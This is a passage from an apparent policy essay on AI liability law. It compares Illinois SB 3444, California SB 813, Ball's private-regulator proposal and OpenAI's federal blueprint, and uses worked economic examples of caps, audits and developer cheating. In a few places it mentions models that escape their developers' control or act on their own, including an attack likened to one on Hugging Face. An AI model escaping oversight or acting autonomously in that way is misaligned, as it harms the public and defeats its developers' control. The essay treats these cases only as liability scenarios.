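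A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for the Illinois shield by accepting the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for federal law, that American companies have already signed the EU's code and that frontier developers already work with the federal testing center, CAISI. The leading developers could therefore probably have qualified largely through commitments they had already made, in which case the shield would have added almost no safety.

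If the developer in the table followed a protocol that cost only 0.05 a year, its chance of causing a catastrophe would rise from 0.2% to 0.78%. The exception for reckless conduct would set a minimum level of spending, but probably a low one. If courts considered any spending below 0.2 reckless, the chance would still be 0.37%.

Other proposals rely on outside bodies to judge whether a developer's safeguards are sufficient. The first version of California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. These organizations' plans would have had to cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and models that escape or act on their own. Under a similar proposal from Ball, the government would license several private regulators, and developers could choose one and submit to yearly audits.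 Ball wants several because nobody yet knows which methods work, and competing regulators could try different ones.

### Who checks

Nobody would have checked a developer's compliance with SB 3444 before an accident. The bill provides for no auditor and sets no penalty, even for making false certifications to the state, which it forbids. Defenders could say that a developer would still have to prove its compliance in court after a catastrophe, and that the risk of losing the shield would keep it honest.

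A cap tied to safeguards might work if investigators always discovered cheating. In the worked example, a company that accepted the cap of 60 and then cheated would owe everything it had after a catastrophe. Cheating would cost it 0.52 a year and complying 0.51, so it would narrowly choose to comply. But if investigators would catch it only half the time, it would expect to owe 80 after a catastrophe. Cheating would then cost it 0.48 a year, including 0.28 spent on safety, so it would cheat. The chance of catastrophe would be 0.25%, higher than with no deal. Checks before an accident matter most for companies like this one, which cannot pay much more than the cap.

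Private certifiers bring a different problem, because the developer is their customer. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. Under the bill, the attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have changed its plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier itself. Ball is a fellow there, though he writes that the views in his paper are his own.

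Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke the license of a private regulator that ignored its clients' failures, and every developer it had certified would lose liability protection. Developers would therefore avoid regulators known to be careless. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt. If all the leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its license would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it. And if revocation applied only to later accidents, a developer that had already caused a disaster would keep its protection for that disaster.

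*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, proposes a simpler remedy. The government could assess frontier developers itself, since there are only about five. Private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for an agency to handle. Where private auditors do the assessments, Khan suggests rotating them or having someone other than the developer choose them.

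### How far the protection would reach

The table shows the main differences between the proposals:

| Proposal | What the developer would get | When it would lose that |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for critical harms | If it caused them intentionally or recklessly |
| California SB 813, first version | A defense against claims for injury and property damage | For intentional misconduct |
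| California SB 813, final version | An audit that courts may consider as evidence | Not applicable |
| Ball's plan | No liability in tort for other people's misuse | For recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No "blanket" safe harbor | Not specified |

The Illinois shield would have covered only the worst accidents. A developer whose model did $900 million of damage would have faced ordinary law, while one whose model did $2 billion might have owed nothing. To count as a critical harm, the damage also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human control in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have qualified under the second category if it did enough damage, though the bill is unclear about how its conditions would apply to a model that escaped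 before release.

The shield would also have helped careless developers more than careful ones. Reasonable care is already a defense to negligence, so in negligence cases the shield would mainly have protected developers that were careless but not reckless. The oil spill cap, by contrast, does not apply to gross negligence.

The first version of California's bill was broader, covering injuries of any size and protecting everyone in the chain, including businesses that used a certified model. The committee's staff gave the example of a taxi company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving software and sends the cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the taxi company or the developer. The staff added that such a company would have a reason not to look for faults, because faults it did not know about could not be used to show intent.

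Ball's safe harbor is narrower because it covers only harm that other people do with a model, such as fraud. If a model escaped from its developer's own tests and attacked someone, the developer would be fully liable. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used its lines, and Ball argues that making developers pay for everything people do with AI would be like charging them for the misdeeds of civilization.

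This comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company cannot easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, but a developer can often refuse a request for help with a bioweapon. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to manipulate among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. Liability for misuse gives developers one reason to do these things well. Under Ball's plan, certification would have to give them that reason instead.

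Ball also suggests a variant in which the safe harbor would stop at, for example, $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have to defend its conduct in court, perhaps with a presumption in its favor. This is nearly the reverse of the Illinois bill, and it makes more economic sense. Ordinary misuse happens often enough for a certifier to learn from it, and customers notice it. Apart from liability, developers have the least reason to be careful about catastrophes.

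OpenAI's blueprint, published on June 2, 2026, has only one sentence on liability. It says the law should preserve accountability for severe harms and should not provide "blanket safe harbors." The word "blanket" leaves room for a conditional safe harbor. Khan calls the sentence "a stance rather than a standard" because it doesn't settle who could sue, how careful a developer must be, or whether following the rules would be a complete defense or only evidence of care.

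The blueprint could also limit liability because OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks," and most American accident law is state law. Unless Congress said clearly that people could still sue, developers could argue that the override had removed victims' claims too. Khan warns that courts will define "the same frontier safety risks" if Congress does not.

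### Why the shields failed

OpenAI testified for SB 3444 in Illinois, and Cutinello's *Daily Line* report on a hearing called the bill an initiative of the company. OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" (PPC Land, 2026). That is a good reason to want uniform rules, but states could agree on safety rules without removing anyone's liability.

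Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and backed a rival bill, SB 3261. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that SB 3261 would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that SB 3444 set the bar "very low," because it is hard to prove that anyone caused an AI accident intentionally. Weil called SB 3444 "pretty indefensible."

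The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The exact figure is weak evidence, because the group was campaigning against the bill and the wording of such a question can greatly change the answer. But the bill's own sponsor, Cunningham, also had doubts, and wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. Another critic, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, preferred compulsory insurance. The bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

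Illinois passed a different bill that month. SB 315 requires outside audits of AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI later praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a common baseline (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). So Illinois got at least one safeguard without offering the liability shield in SB 3444. A legislature that wanted a more burdensome safeguard, such as a long delay before release, might find the industry less willing to accept it.

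California weakened its proposed liability protection in stages. After the Judiciary Committee's criticism, McNerney replaced the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The version the governor signed on September 9, 2026, dropped the presumption too. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for designating independent auditors. Developers need not hire one, but if they do, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

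The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued for roughly this result. Courts already consider whether a company followed good industry standards, so a careful developer can use a certificate in its defense without a special law. But the final version gives developers little reason to volunteer.

### Why liability and regulation work better together

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules control a danger better: who knows more about it, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first factor favors liability because developers know more about their models than any agency does. The second and third favor regulation because a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer and victims might not be able to trace the harm.

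Shavell's model combines regulation and liability. Companies differ in how much harm they could do, and each knows its own risk. The regulator knows only the average, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it may be too weak.

Two invented developers show how this works. A catastrophe at one would do $100 billion of harm, and at the other $1.9 trillion. Assume for simplicity that both could pay in full but that victims would win only 60% of the time, and that prevention works as in the worked example. The last column adds both developers' safety spending to the expected harm:

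| Rule | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 0.78, no liability | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| Liability, no standard | 0.22 | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| Liability and a standard of 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 1.66 |
| The same, with a cap of 60 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4.64 |

Liability lets the regulator set a much lower standard than it would otherwise need. The low standard constrains the developer that liability would leave careless, and liability makes the dangerous developer do more than the standard requires. Shavell proves that this holds generally as long as liability isn't too weak. If liability is very weak, it adds nothing, and the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability.

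A cap of 60 produces that second situation. The riskier developer stops at the legal minimum, and the total cost nearly triples. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to 0.78 to repair the damage, and even then the safer developer would waste money while the riskier one did too little. A legislature that grants a low cap therefore needs stricter safety rules than one that does not, but SB 3444 would have combined a liability shield with hardly any safety rules.

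In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) reach a similar result for negligence. Under uncertainty, negligence law alone leads to inefficient precautions, and a safety standard can correct this. The best standard is again lower than it would be without liability. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the proof needs one more mild assumption. The result suits frontier AI because no developer can yet know what care a court would consider reasonable.

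Combining liability with safety regulation can also help when damages do not fully compensate victims, as with deaths. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows this for dangers that potential victims can partly avoid. A cap leaves anyone whose losses exceed it without full compensation, which strengthens the case for regulation.

In an extension of Shavell's model, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not, so a standard can correct companies that underestimate their own risk. Regulators may also know more than developers about some AI risks. OpenAI's blueprint notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons that no company has. Where such knowledge matters, a standard could improve the behavior of even a developer that faced unlimited liability.

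### How a good deal can go bad

A deal that reduces risk when the legislature passes it may not keep doing so as models become more dangerous. The developer in the earlier example has assets of 100 and accepts a cap of 60 in return for spending 0.45 on precautions. Suppose its next models are three times as dangerous, with a 3% chance of catastrophe if it takes no precautions. Without the deal, the developer would spend 0.54, and the chance would stay at 0.2%. With the deal, it has no reason to spend more than the required 0.45, and the chance rises to 0.32%.

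Legal definitions of frontier AI have already become outdated in this way. Ball points out that many thresholds based on the computing used in training missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from additional training afterward. Developers also update their models almost weekly, he notes, so a certificate for one version may be weak evidence about the next. He would have private bodies certify the company and its practices, whereas California's amended bill would have certified individual models. Certifying the company makes it harder to use an old model's certificate to cover a new one, but it also gives the certifier a vaguer question to answer.

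A requirement can also lead developers to spend money on the wrong things. The California committee's staff feared a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers. Suppose a legislature offers a company a liability cap of 20 if it spends 0.45 on safeguards. If all the money goes to useful work, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.11%. If a third goes to paperwork, the chance is 0.22%, slightly higher than with no deal. The company would still accept, because its expected cost would be about 0.49 a year with the deal and 0.52 without it.

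Better standards might reduce the waste, but the science behind them is barely developed. Khan says there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape human control, or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The software industry group BSA argued in 2026 that California's standards might diverge from international ones. With common standards, developers would not have to repeat the same tests in every state, though Khan notes that a single set is also easier for the industry to shape.

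A shield can also keep information from the public. Lawsuits let victims demand a company's internal records, which may show regulators and other developers what went wrong. Ball doubts this helps much, since most cases are settled or dismissed and very few reach trial. But companies often have to hand over documents before they settle, and one case about a rogue agent could reveal more than years of redacted reports. Immunity that ended cases early would also protect some reckless developers, because victims would need those records to prove recklessness.

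### Which terms decide the outcome

The same offer can make one developer safer and another more dangerous. The table gives the yearly chance of catastrophe if every company could have a cap of 60 in return for spending 0.45:

| Company's assets | Without the deal | With the deal on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 1% (it refuses) |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 250 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

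The poorest company refuses because the safeguards would cost it more than the small liability it now expects to pay. The two richest accept and cut their safety spending. Raising the requirement to 0.55 would make the deal good for the company with 250, but the company with 100 would then refuse it. A legislature could avoid this by requiring more from richer companies, but it would need to know how much care each one would take without the deal. It could also require the safeguards from everyone and reserve any cap for developers that did much more.

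The height of the cap matters less under strict, well-enforced rules. But lawmakers can't be sure that they have chosen the right safeguards, and liability would make developers look for safeguards the rules missed. This is a reason to keep the cap high even with good rules, and to exclude from it the accidents over which the developer has most control, as Ball's exclusion for a company's own escaped models does.

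The legal form of the protection also matters. If a certificate serves only as evidence, as in California's final law, the developer still has to persuade a court that it took care, whereas a presumption requires the victim to show that it did not. A developer with a certificate would win more cases than one without, but could still lose if it had ignored a known danger. In Illinois, a victim of a critical harm who proved the same carelessness would have collected nothing without also proving recklessness or intent.
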